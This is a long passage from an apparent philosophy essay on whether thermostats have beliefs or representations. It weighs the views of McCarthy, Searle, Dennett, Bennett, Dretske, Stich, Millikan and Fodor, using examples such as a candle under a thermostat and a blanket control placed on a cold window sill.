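In the draft, McCarthy wrote that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only if doing so is the best way to express what someone knows about it, and only if the beliefs satisfy axioms like those in his 1979 paper. He thought thermostats sometimes meet these conditions. Suppose somebody tells a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot", so that it turns off the furnace. McCarthy considered this a proper use of concepts the child already has.

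In the example, the room is at 19 °C and the furnace is running. The candle warms the strip past 21 °C, so the contact opens and the furnace stops, although the room is still cold. The child can predict this, and that the furnace will start again some time after somebody takes the candle away, just by knowing what happens when a person is fooled.

Searle could accept the candle example and still say that describing the thermostat as having beliefs is only a useful metaphor. "Water seeks its own level" helps a child predict what will happen when a pipe connects two tanks, even though water doesn't seek anything. A metaphor works when the things compared are alike in the respect that matters for the prediction, so a successful prediction cannot show that the description is literally true. The candle example supports McCarthy's claim that talk of thermostat beliefs is useful, but Searle hardly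 denied that claim.

McCarthy's word "sometimes" is also a problem for him. For the child, beliefs may be the best way to express what she knows about the thermostat. A heating engineer who has taken off the cover can express what he knows in terms of the strip. The usefulness of ascribing beliefs therefore varies with the observer, which is reasonable. But Searle had accused McCarthy of making it *true* that nearly everything has beliefs, and a rule about when it is useful to mention beliefs does not answer that charge. To answer it, McCarthy has to rely on the criteria in his 1979 paper.

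The draft also contains an early version of McCarthy's comparison between thermostats and the numbers 0 and 1. As a reply to Searle, the comparison addresses the complaint that McCarthy's claim puts minds everywhere. Mathematicians who count 1 as a number can still distinguish it from a million. Similarly, McCarthy could accept that thermostats have beliefs and then describe how people differ from them, such as by reasoning and having beliefs about their own beliefs.

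Searle would not have accepted this. He wrote that a computer's understanding is zero, unlike his own understanding of German, which was partial. In terms of McCarthy's comparison, they disagreed about whether the thermostat is a one or a zero, and the comparison cannot show which of them is right.

### Can a whole believe what no part believes?

Donald Walter, of the Brain Research Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the thermostat against a different part of Searle's article. Some of Searle's critics had said that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. He also imagined the man working water pipes instead of shuffling symbols, and thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together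 might understand Chinese.

In *The Thermostat and the Philosophy Professor*, Walter pointed out that neither a bimetallic strip nor a furnace keeps the temperature within limits by itself. The two can still regulate it together, just as Searle can see even though neither a retina nor an optic nerve sees by itself.

Walter was right that a whole can do what none of its parts can. This removes one reason for denying that a system understands or believes something, but it gives no reason to think that the system does. We can check with a thermometer whether the strip and the furnace together keep the room within limits, but we have no comparable way to check whether together they believe that the room is cold.

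The same gap appears if we adapt the Chinese room to heating. Suppose a woman sits in a booth with a blue lamp, a red lamp and a lever. She pushes the lever up when the blue lamp lights and pulls it down when the red one does. Unknown to her, the blue lamp lights when a distant room cools to 19 °C, the red lamp lights when it warms to 21 °C, and the lever controls the furnace. She does part of a thermostat's job but has no beliefs about that room.

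In his draft, McCarthy agreed that the man in Searle's example does not understand Chinese, but contended that the process the man carries out does, provided that certain other conditions for understanding hold. This suggests he would have responded that the system of sensor, lamps, woman and lever might believe that the room is cold even though the woman does not. The booth example shows that someone can do the thermostat's work without having the belief, but it leaves open whether the system has it.

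### What Searle would need to show

Searle answered his critics in *Intrinsic Intentionality*. A state has *intrinsic intentionality* if it is about something regardless of how an observer interprets it. One of his examples was the belief of Jimmy Carter, then the US president, that he could win the election. Searle contrasted this with the German sentence "Es regnet", which has no mental states and means "it is raining" only because people use it that way. He called statements about what such things mean *observer-relative ascriptions*, and he thought that statements about what thermostats believe are observer-relative too.

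Searle argues that some intentionality must be intrinsic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as saying that observer-relative ascriptions "are always dependent on the intrinsic intentionality of the observers". If every state were about something only because an observer interpreted it that way, the interpretation would itself be about something, so it would need another observer to interpret it, and so on without end.

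This argument is fairly persuasive, but it establishes less than Searle needed. If it is sound, some states are about things without anybody interpreting them. It does not show which states these are, so it cannot rule out that a thermostat's states are among them.

The comparison with a sentence is also imperfect, because a sentence's meaning depends on convention. If German speakers agreed tomorrow to use "Es regnet" for snow, the sentence would mean that it is snowing. Householders cannot change the temperature at which the strip closes the contact merely by agreeing to, and the thermostat would go on switching the furnace if they all moved out. The figures on the dial are like words, since the same position can be marked 20 in Celsius or 68 in Fahrenheit, but the link between the strip and the temperature does not depend on interpretation. Whether such a link can make the strip's state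 about the temperature depends on how a state comes to be about anything.

To exclude the thermostat, Searle needed a test for intrinsic intentionality that doesn't just assume that people pass and thermostats fail. One candidate is consciousness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle identified intrinsic intentionality with conscious intentionality. In a 1979 paper, he had been more cautious, writing that he believed only beings *capable* of conscious states can have intentional ones. This weaker version is more plausible, because people keep their beliefs in dreamless sleep, but he wrote that he did not know how to demonstrate it. Even if he was right, someone would still have to show that thermostats are incapable of consciousness.

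The other candidate is what a thing's material can do. In his abstract, Searle assumed as an empirical fact that features of the brain produce intentionality, and inferred that anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. In his response to the commentators, he wrote that to prove that thermostats have beliefs in his sense, someone would have to show, for example, that "by some miracle" they had nervous systems capable of supporting mental states.

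Yet Searle accepted in the article that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of different stuff. So a nervous system like ours is unnecessary, but he did not explain which of the brain's powers matter. Marshall asked how Searle would know he had built a mind out of silicon unless he could describe in general terms what it had in common with a human mind. Walter also asked him to be more explicit about these powers.

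Searle thought that which materials can produce intentionality is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. Chemists can test for photosynthesis by looking for sugar made from carbon dioxide and water. The obvious test for intentionality is intelligent behaviour, but Searle had designed the Chinese room to show that behaviour is not enough. Without another test, he could not establish that brass and steel are unable to produce intentionality, although hardly anyone thinks it likely that they can.

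### Did McCarthy say "in exactly the same sense"?

Searle wrote that McCarthy wanted us to accept that thermostats have beliefs "in exactly the same sense" as people, and to count this as a discovery of "strong AI". He defined strong AI as the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has mental states and that its program thereby explains human thought. McCarthy rejected the second claim, writing in his draft that a program that understands is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is.

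The phrase about the same sense also doesn't appear in the sentence that Searle quoted. Earlier in the article, Searle had reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders of AI, claimed that computers understand in exactly the sense that humans do. McCarthy considered a statement about a machine legitimate if it only expressed the same *information* about the machine as it would about a person.

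Still, Searle exaggerated only slightly. McCarthy (1979) proposed constructing theories of belief in the simpler setting of machines and later applying them to humans. That plan makes little sense if "belief" means one thing for machines and another for people. McCarthy seems to have thought that the word has the same sense for both, but that people have vastly more beliefs of vastly more kinds. Similarly, someone can say that a garden pond and the Pacific both contain water, in the same sense, without overlooking the difference in size.

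Searle's objection does not refute McCarthy's claim. It does show that the usefulness of ascribing beliefs to a thermostat cannot support the conclusion that it literally has them, because a good metaphor would be equally useful. Anyone who says that the thermostat's state is a belief, and not just like one in some respects, has to explain what makes any state a belief, including a person's.

McCarthy's account is weakest on this last point. He remarked that it is perhaps never "logically required" to ascribe mental qualities even to humans. But a woman alone on an island can believe that the night is cold when nobody is ascribing anything to her. McCarthy could say that a good belief predicate for her exists even though nobody has worked it out. However, a predicate is good partly because it agrees with people's ideas of what she would believe, and those ideas are themselves beliefs or depend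 on them. This is not a problem for thermostats, because the people who judge the predicate are not thermostats, but it means that McCarthy's explanation of people's beliefs relies on beliefs that people already have.

McCarthy had apparently not thought about the problem in Searle's terms. In his 1986 letter to Dennett, he wrote that Dennett seemed to have understood how the two of them differed from Searle. He added that he had never heard the phrase "derived intentionality" before, and he asked who had invented it. Philosophers use the phrase for the aboutness that words and other signs get from the people who use them.

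## How much must be added to a thermostat before it is a believer?

McCarthy had no good account of what makes a person's state a belief, but Dennett had one that he applied to people and thermostats alike. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that a believer is any system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and extensively by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that being a believer takes nothing more. If he was right, researchers should examine how well the predictions work instead of searching people for a special ingredient that thermostats lack.

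### Three ways to predict the same thermostat

Dennett distinguished three strategies of prediction, which he called *stances*. Each can be used to predict when the simple thermostat from the earlier examples will turn the heating on. The thermostat is set to 20 °C, the heating is off, and the room is at 20 °C and cooling by 0.1 °C a minute.

Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what an object will do from its materials and the laws of physics. For a thermostat, that means finding the length of the strip, the thickness of the brass and the steel, and the gap between the strip and the contact. One can calculate from these figures that the strip will close the contact at 19 °C, which the room will reach in ten minutes.

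On the *design stance*, one ignores the materials and assumes that the object will do what its designer intended. The manual gives the set point and the dead band, so one predicts that the heating will come on at 19 °C, in ten minutes. The same reasoning works for an electronic thermostat with no bimetallic strip, but it fails if the device is faulty. If the contact has corroded, one can predict from the physical stance, but not from the design stance, that no current will flow.

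Someone who takes the *intentional stance* toward an object treats it as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. They would predict, for example, that the thermostat will start the furnace in ten minutes because it wants the room to be comfortable, will by then believe that the room is too cold, and believes that the furnace warms the room.

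This last prediction depends on information from the thermostat's manual. A rational agent that wanted the room at 20 °C would have no obvious reason to wait until 19 °C to turn on the heating. To arrive at ten minutes, the predictor has to look up the dead band and define "too cold" to match it. The intentional stance alone supports only the looser prediction that the heating will eventually come on if the room keeps cooling.

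### Moving the thermostat to another job

Dennett was prepared, "going along with the gag", to grant a simple thermostat about half a dozen beliefs. On his account, it can have beliefs about whether the room is at the wrong temperature and whether the boiler is running, and it can believe that starting the boiler is the way to warm the room. McCarthy granted his thermostat fewer beliefs, and none about whether the heat was on.

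Dennett then took most of it back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can say only that it believes that *A* is too *F* or too *G*, and that it should do *K* if it wants *A* to be more *F*. Nothing inside the control mechanism makes these beliefs fit a room better than a water tank. If an engineer replaces the temperature sensor with a float and the boiler with a pump, the same mechanism will regulate the water level in a tank. With other attachments, it could regulate the speed of a train.

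He then imagined improving the device by giving it an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. If it also had some knowledge of geography and learned that it was in Winnipeg in December, it could conclude that it was probably somewhere cold. It could also choose and buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the same internal organisation could do.

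The table turns this idea into a series of five upgrades, each of which keeps the features of the one before.

| Thermostat | New ability | What this rules out | A job that it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | Very little | Fill a tank when the water is low |
| Timetable | Keeps the room at 20 °C by day and 16 °C at night | Almost nothing more | Keep a tank fuller by day than at night |
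| Shiver detector | Also starts the furnace when a camera detects shivering | Jobs with only one sign of trouble | Fill a tank that has a float and a pressure alarm |
| Blinds | Opens the blinds instead of starting the furnace if the sun is out | Jobs with only one remedy | Fill a tank that has a pump and a hatch for rain |
| Forecasting | Uses its location, the date and the outdoor temperature to start warming the house early | Nearly all ordinary tanks | Fill a tank that drains into a very unusual lake |
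| Household manager | Sees and understands speech, buys fuel, finds draughts and learns from its mistakes | Practically everything else | None that anyone is likely to find |

The lake needs some explanation. A house loses heat at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between the temperatures indoors and outdoors:

rate of loss = *k* × (inside − outside)

A tank that drains through a long, narrow pipe into a lake loses water in the same way that a house loses heat, with water levels in place of temperatures. The forecasting thermostat's formula would also work for the tank if the lake's level rose and fell just as the outdoor temperature does in Winnipeg. Such a lake probably does not exist, so temperature is by far the most sensible interpretation of the formula, but it is not the only possible one.

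Dennett thought that enriching a system could leave only one interpretation in practice, but that others would always remain possible in principle. Engineers could connect the household manager to a water tank and feed its camera fabricated pictures of a chilly family, timed to match the water level. Without the fake pictures, it would detect the switch at once and behave differently. Dennett thought that even a person could be moved to another planet without noticing, but only if the planet was a virtually perfect copy of Earth.

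Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat begins to really represent the world. A simple thermostat has a minimal representation, fancier thermostats and household robots have more demanding ones, and humans come at the end of the same series.

### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted to stop Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". He accepted that thermostats share with animals the bare skeleton of belief and desire, because a thermostat does whatever it "thinks" will bring about what it "wants". A vending machine lacks even that, since it does nothing to get coins.

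Bennett asked why anyone should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires when chemistry offers deeper and more precise explanations. One reason is that we don't know the chemistry, but he thought there was a better one. A hungry animal runs, digs, climbs or swims, depending on what it sees, hears or smells. Each movement has a physical explanation, but no single physical explanation covers all of these episodes and nothing else. We can cover exactly these episodes by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. This also lets us make predictions we otherwise couldn't, such as that the animal will go after a particular rabbit in one way or another.

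Under the *unity condition*, a belief-and-desire explanation is legitimate only if it unites behaviour that no single mechanical explanation unites. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett applied this condition to a thermostat that does what it can to keep a room close to 68 degrees. The thermostat's switch closes whenever its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70, which explains all the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. Bennett held that in such a case the explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is false.

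Applying the condition requires counting mechanisms, and Bennett gave some guidance on how to do that. A single mechanism links one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement, as when an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical. Two links that differ only in the settings of a few adjustable quantities count as one mechanism. An animal that always catches flies in the same way can still meet the condition if very different sights, sounds and smells set it off, because all they have in common is that they are evidence of a fly.

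By this count, the timetable thermostat fails along with the simple one, since the timetable only resets a number. The shiver detector adds a second link, from shivering to the furnace, but that doesn't seem to be enough either. In a 1983 commentary quoted in Dennett's *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, Bennett wrote that the mechanical account wins even if it needs two generalisations, or perhaps three.

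The thermostat with blinds has four links, because either a low reading or a shiver can lead to the furnace or the blinds, depending on the sun. It is the first model with more links than the number Bennett clearly dismissed. He treated the condition as a matter of degree and graded intermediate cases "permissible but not very good". Even that grade would be generous here, because four lines of text can still describe everything the device does.

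Dennett and Bennett were measuring different things, so they give different weight to a thermostat's ability to forecast. It is a big step by Dennett's measure, because it rules out nearly every job except heating a house. Bennett's measure makes it hardly a step, because the date, the location and the outdoor temperature all go into one formula, and a colder day only changes the numbers.

The household manager is the first model that clearly passes. It may detect the cold from its thermometer, frost on the window or a child's complaint, and respond by starting the furnace, ordering oil or asking someone to shut the door. The inputs have nothing in common except that each is evidence that the manager can do something to warm people up. Someone who has never seen it deal with a broken window can predict that it will do something about one.

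Bennett also required a reason for predictions of this kind. If a device contained a hundred mechanisms that all warmed the room by luck, there would be no reason to expect a hundred and first that did the same. Natural selection, a designer's purpose or the ability to learn can each provide a reason, and the household manager has the last two. Even so, it has met only some necessary conditions for belief. Bennett allowed that belief may also require the right sort of internal route from input to output, and a way for information received now to affect what the system does later.

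### Dennett's reply

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, answered that one theorist's unifying concept may be another's "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms". A tropism is an automatic response to a stimulus, and a disjunction of them is just a list. For the thermostat with blinds, "It wants people to be warm" is shorthand for four wired-in responses. A sceptic could say the same about the household manager or an animal, only with a much longer list.

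Bennett could reply that the household manager's list would be impossibly long and would change as it learned. That is a good reason to talk about the manager's goals instead, but it doesn't establish how long a list has to be. Kinds of input are also harder to count in a machine than Bennett's examples suggest. He held that inputs are of one sensory kind if the animal itself detects the same thing in each, such as the smell of fear. Frost and a shivering child look nothing alike to us, but both reach the household manager's program as grids of numbers from the same camera. Bennett would presumably count them as two kinds, but he gave no rule for deciding this in a machine.

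Dennett also denied that any system, human or otherwise, fully meets the ideal of an intentional system. Systems only approximate it, some better than others, just as no bearing is completely free of friction. Bennett had already accepted that the matter is one of degree, so they disagreed mainly about whether a thermostat is at the bottom of the scale, as Dennett thought, or below it, as Bennett did.

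Dennett's own definition partly supports Bennett here. It requires behaviour to be "reliably and voluminously" predictable. A simple thermostat's behaviour is reliably predictable, but it does only two things.

In the later essay about Bennett's work, Dennett complained that Bennett had missed an intermediate possibility, that a creature can do things for reasons without *having* those reasons. Some gazelles leap high when a predator chases them. According to Dennett, this signals to the predator that they are too fit to be worth chasing, though neither the gazelle nor the predator needs to understand why the signal works. He feared that Bennett's condition would rule out this kind of explanation.

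There is a reason why the heating comes on at 19 °C, which is that people get cold, but the thermostat doesn't have that reason in any sense that a person would. Once we make this distinction, we have less need to say that the thermostat *believes* anything.

### Does belief depend on who is predicting?

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes an early statement by Dennett that the success of the intentional stance is "settled pragmatically", without reference to whether the object really has beliefs. If having beliefs only meant that someone found the stance useful for prediction, a thermostat would be a believer for a householder who relies on the stance but not for an engineer who can do without it. By 1981 Dennett wanted to discourage the conclusion that belief depends on the observer. He wrote that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work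 is an objective fact.

Dennett had some trouble keeping to this view. He imagined a claim that the lectern in his lecture room was a rational agent that believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett excluded the lectern because the intentional stance gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have, and because we chose its beliefs to fit what we knew it would do. The first reason also applies to the thermostat, because the engineer already knows what it will do.

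The philosopher Robert Nozick extended the problem to people. He imagined Martians so clever that they could predict everything humans do by calculating the motion of every particle. Humans would be to them what simple thermostats are to engineers. Would people then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view?

Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. They might predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares, but unless they saw that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market, they would miss a pattern that exists whether or not anyone uses it. In another example, a man phones his wife to say that he is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her side of the call can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a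 bottle in it. To make the same prediction, the Martians have to calculate every turn of the journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away.

This answer is convincing for people, but it does not work for the simple thermostat. An engineer who thought only about brass and steel would miss a pattern, because an electronic sensor could do the same job as the strip. But the design-stance description "on at 19 °C, off at 21 °C" captures that pattern completely. Nobody has a comparable description of the stockbroker that leaves out what he believes and wants.

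Bennett's condition makes the same distinction without referring to anyone's abilities. The philosopher Donald Davidson took him to mean that a creature could stop counting as a believer when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether there *is* a single mechanism, not on whether anyone knows about it. The limits of human knowledge, on which McCarthy's six reasons rested, can therefore explain why people find it convenient to talk about beliefs, but they don't determine which things have them.

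### Does gradual change remove the difference?

Dennett was probably right that none of the five upgrades on its own turns a mere device into a believer. The two ends of the series can still be very different, and Dennett wrote that they differ so greatly in degree that understanding the inside of a simple system is very little help in understanding a human being.

One reason is the number of situations a complex system must handle. Each additional yes-or-no sensor doubles the number of combinations of readings, so ten sensors give 1,024 combinations and thirty give more than a billion. A designer can wire in a separate response to each of four combinations but not to each of a billion. The household manager therefore needs some efficient way to build its responses from reusable parts, much as speakers build sentences from words. Dennett thought that the brain must have solved this problem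 too. Language was the only model anyone had of such a solution, though he warned that this did not guarantee that the brain works in a language-like way. So the internal organisation has to change substantially somewhere in the series, even if the change is spread over several upgrades.

Small steps can also have large effects. Water cooled one degree at a time still freezes at 0 °C. Someone who thinks belief requires learning, for example, will say that the ability to learn is such a threshold, even if it looks like a small addition. The series cannot refute that view, because it shows only that we can add the parts one by one.

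We also can't tell from a series of increasingly complex thermostats whether the simplest one has a little belief or none. A boy who grows into a tall man doesn't become tall on any particular day. At one metre, he has some height but isn't even slightly tall. Dennett in effect treated belief like height, which everything in the series has to some degree, while Bennett treated it like being tall, which the simplest thermostat is not.

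Bennett held that a thermostat has no beliefs, because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does. Dennett held that it has some degree of belief, because the intentional stance works on it, at least a little. But that reason applies to lightning too. Dennett had heard an electrician explain how to protect a water pump by saying that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking another. He thought that trying to sort such cases into real believers and merely apparent ones would be an endless task.

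## Can a thermostat's states be about temperature, and can they be wrong?

A state can represent something without being a belief. A fuel gauge's needle represents how much petrol is in the tank, and nobody thinks the gauge believes anything. So even if Bennett was right that thermostats have no beliefs, the bend of the strip might still be about the temperature. Since a representation can be incorrect, one way to test this is to look for a case in which the strip misrepresents the temperature.

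The electric-blanket instructions that McCarthy collected contain what looks like such a case. Besides the warning about radiators, the manufacturer warned owners not to put the control on a window sill in a cold draught, where it would "think" the entire room was cold and make the bed too hot. Suppose the room is at 20 °C, the air on the sill is at 14 °C, and the control contains a bimetallic strip. The strip bends as brass and steel should at 14 °C, and an engineer who tested it would find no fault. Why call this an error about the room rather than a correct reading of the sill?

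McCarthy's remarks don't settle this. In another draft of his popular article, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), he ascribed at most three thoughts to the control: "it's too hot", "it's too cold" and "it's ok". The "it" could be the room, the sill or the bed. He also wrote that nobody should ascribe more mental qualities to a machine than its structure and behaviour warrant. The control behaves the same way whether the whole room is at 14 °C or only the sill is, so someone applying this rule strictly might not ascribe to it any thoughts about the room.

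McCarthy wanted machines to be capable of error. In his notes for the article, he considered the complaint that "the computer wants more paper" is just a long-winded way of saying that the printer is out of paper. He answered that the computer may mistakenly believe the printer is almost out. If we could always reinterpret a machine's state so that it was true, we could never describe such a mistake.

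### Indication

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever it reliably varies with. The philosopher Fred Dretske called this relation *indication*. In *Building Belief*, Stich (1990) describes one state as indicating another if the first would not have occurred unless the second had. Smoke indicates fire, and tree rings indicate growth.

The curvature of the strip indicates the temperature of the strip and the air touching it. On an inside wall, away from draughts, it also indicates the room's temperature, because the strip would not bend that far unless the room were that cold. On the sill, the strip bends that far while the room is at 20 °C, so its curvature there does not indicate the room's temperature.

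On this theory, error is impossible. The curvature indicates that the room is cold only if the room is cold, so the control can't misrepresent a warm room as cold. If someone pushes the strip with a finger, its curvature indicates only that either the room is cold or someone is pushing the strip, which is true.

One might repair the theory by asking what the curvature indicates in normal surroundings and counting anything else as a mistake. Dretske allowed that what something indicates can depend on local conditions. His doorbell's ringing indicated that someone was at the door, but it would not have done so in a neighbourhood where animals regularly pressed the button.

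Stich objected that the boundaries of such a neighbourhood can be indeterminate. He imagined birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies because they taste foul. Viceroys, which look like monarchs but lack the foul taste, are common at one end of the birds' range and absent at the other. A bird's internal state indicates only "monarch or viceroy" at the first end and "monarch" at the second. Somewhere in between, where viceroys are very rare, a bird avoids one, and Stich saw no principled way to decide whether the bird was mistaken.

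The same problem arises for the blanket control if we move it from the bedside to the sill ten centimetres at a time. A vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side, so this problem isn't fatal. The word "normal" raises a worse one. In a house where the control has always stood on the sill, the sill is its normal place in the sense of its usual place. But the manufacturer meant that the control *ought* to stand somewhere else, and no fact about what varies with what can establish that.

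### What the strip is for

Dretske explained misrepresentation as a failure to perform a function. He defined a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how things stand with something else. A state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so on a particular occasion, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood even while it fails to pump.

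The manufacturer put a strip in the control because the strip's curvature indicates the temperature of the room when the control is in the right place, so indicating that temperature is the strip's function. On the sill, the strip doesn't do this, and the control misrepresents the room although no part of it is broken. McCarthy's candle causes the same kind of error in a wall thermostat by heating the strip. The thermostat is wrong even though the strip is hot, because the strip's function is to indicate the temperature of the room.

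In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. The heating came on at this moment because the room cooled to 19 °C, which he called the *triggering cause*. Cooling turns on the heating, rather than ringing a bell or doing nothing, because somebody connected the strip to the furnace, which he called the *structuring cause*. What the strip indicates helps to explain this connection, but only because a person knew what it indicated and wanted a warm room.

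Dretske thought that in an animal that learns, the same kind of explanation works without the person. Stich illustrates his argument with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage fitted with a light and a bar:

1. The rat has an internal state, C, that occurs when the light is on. At first C has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar.
2. Pressing the bar produces food only when the light is on.
3. After some training, C causes the rat to press the bar.
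4. C has come to do this *because* it indicates that the light is on, which is when pressing the bar is worthwhile.
5. C has thereby acquired the function of indicating that the light is on. It now represents the light, and since it also helps to control behaviour, it is a belief or at least a "proto-belief".

According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, Dretske also thought that a belief leads to action only when there is a suitable motivational state, so a rat that has just eaten may notice the light but not press the bar.

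By this standard a thermostat has a representation but no belief. The rat's brain now works as it does because of what C indicates, whereas the thermostat's strip is there because a manufacturer chose it for what it indicates.

Some philosophers object that indication does not explain even this much. A plain steel bar would warm and cool with the room, so its temperature would indicate the room's just as well, but the bar would hardly change shape and so could not work the switch. On this view, the explanation is that the strip's curvature mirrors the rise and fall of the temperature. Dretske can fairly reply that the curvature explains how the strip closes the contact, but a strip that bent at random would close it too, and no manufacturer would use one.

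### Which temperature?

Stich raised the harder problem that a function may not single out one thing for a state to be about. When the light in the Skinner box is on, the experimenter has closed one switch, a second switch has connected the bar to the food dispenser, and pressing the bar will produce food. C indicates all of this, and even that the city's power grid is working. Stich was happy to rule out the power grid but did not know how to choose among the others. He found the same difficulty with a dog that hides in the basement when its master fumbles drunkenly with the door lock. The dog's internal state could be about the sound, the drunkenness or the coming beating. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) also concluded that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thought that parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

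The strip's function could be to indicate its own temperature, that of the nearby air, or that of the room. The control is wrong when it stands on the sill only if the strip's function is to indicate the room's temperature. Unlike a rat, an artefact comes with instructions, which can be evidence of its function. The manufacturer told owners to put the control in a place neither hotter nor colder than the room, which makes sense only if the control is meant to track the room's temperature.

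The philosopher Ruth Millikan offered a way to narrow the choice without instructions, by examining what *uses* a state instead of what causes it. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, explains her view with an instrument built to detect radiation leaks. If no leak ever happens, any alarm it gives will be false. The alarms still represent leaks, even though they have never varied with them, because of the job they do for whoever responds to them.

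The blanket's heating circuit uses the state of the strip to control when it warms the bed. Warming the bed does some good if the sleeper would otherwise be cold, but not if only the strip and the air on the sill are cold. Millikan's approach therefore rules out the interpretations of the strip's state on which the control is right.

"The room is cold" and "the sleeper will be cold" both remain possible readings of the control's state, and one can be true while the other is false. If the bed stands under the same window, a control on the sill may be wrong about the room and right about the sleeper. In the original example, though, it is wrong on either reading. We can therefore accept Stich's point that there may be no exact sentence the control gets wrong and still claim that it gets something wrong.

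The anticipator, the short wire that heats the strip in some wall thermostats, is a good test of both versions of the theory. Suppose it brings the strip to 21 °C while the room is still at 20.5 °C, so that the furnace stops early. The strip's function is then more naturally described as indicating that the room is about to reach 21 °C. Millikan's approach gives this answer directly, because that is the condition in which stopping the furnace early does its job. If the strip's function is instead to indicate the room's present temperature, the manufacturer has deliberately built in an error that makes the thermostat work better, which is possible but odd.

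### Is a designer's purpose second-rate?

People gave the strip its function, and Dretske thought that this kind of function could not make a state mean anything *to the machine*. His worry is close to Searle's demand for intrinsic intentionality, and it becomes more pressing when a device's purpose changes. Dennett discussed a drinks machine built to accept US quarters and then moved to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa had the same weight, size and metal. Accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake in the United States, but once a Panamanian owner has chosen the machine to take quarter-balboas, the mistake is accepting a US quarter, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Similarly, if a gardener moves the blanket control to the sill to control a heater for seedlings, its reading of 14 °C is no longer an error.

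Dennett replied that people are in the same position. Natural selection gave eyes and brains their functions, and it is as external to any individual as a manufacturer is to a thermostat. Unlike a manufacturer, it has no intentions. If a thermostat's function counts for less because it came from outside, then so do the functions of our eyes.

Dretske could reply that learning is different, because the rat's own history gives C its function. But this means that no innate state can be a belief, which Dretske accepted. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has learned anything, so the state that guides it isn't a belief. Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, also asked when the learning is supposed to stop. An odd response to a reflection is an error only after training has settled what C is for, and nothing marks when that happens.

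Dretske thought that an artefact such as a robot could acquire meanings of its own by learning from its surroundings, but that it would not have any when it left the factory.

A designer's purpose seems able to set a standard that a state can fail to meet. A visitor cannot make the control right about the sill just by interpreting it that way. The gardener can, but only by giving the control a new job. However, the purpose does not make the error matter to the control. A rat that keeps pressing the bar in the dark gets nothing for its effort and may change its habits. When the blanket overheats, the sleeper sweats and the control carries on as before. Anyone who thinks a believer must have something to lose by being wrong has a reason to deny that the thermostat has beliefs, but not to deny that its strip represents the room.

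### Why paramecia don't qualify

Fodor set a much higher standard. In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), he wanted to attribute mental representations to people but not to the paramecium, a single-celled organism. His test was whether a system can respond to *nonnomic* properties, those that do not figure in laws of nature.

Temperature is a nomic property, since a law connects it with the expansion of metals. Being a birthday present is not a nomic property, because presents come in every size, weight and material, and no law describes their effect on the eye. A child can still recognise one. On Fodor's account, she detects properties that laws do connect with her senses, such as the shine of the paper, and infers that the object is a present. The inference requires her to represent things. A thermostat doesn't need to infer anything, because a law connects the temperature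 with the bending of its metal strip. On this view, the control on the sill represents neither the room nor the sill, so it cannot be wrong about either.

The test applies to whole systems, so a person who can recognise presents passes it, even though their feeling that the bath is hot is also a response to a nomic property.

The test may be circular, however. Being a US quarter is a nonnomic property, because it depends on which country issued the coin. A drinks machine might respond to that property, or only to the coin's weight, size and metal. Laws connect these physical properties with the machine's sensors, so we can explain everything it does without mentioning quarters. But if Fodor was right about how the child identifies the present, we could in principle explain her response in the same way, starting from the light that reaches her eyes. To insist that she responds to the present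 while the machine responds only to the coin's physical properties, we seem to need to know already that she has representations and the machine does not.

Fodor's best answer is probably to appeal to variety. The child can recognise a present from its wrapping, a whisper behind a door or a bulge under her parents' bed, and no single physical property covers all of these. His test would then be similar to Bennett's unity condition, with the same difficulty of deciding how much variety is enough. A simple thermostat fails by any reasonable standard, because it responds to one property in one way.

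The test is more convincing as an account of minds than of error. If burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, nearly everybody would call it a false alarm, even though laws fully explain how the smoke affected the sensor. Fodor could reply that "false" here reflects only what people want from the alarm, and he said something like this to Dennett about the drinks machine. But then he needs to show that users' purposes cannot make a state false, and his test doesn't show that.

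### Does a governor represent the speed of its engine?

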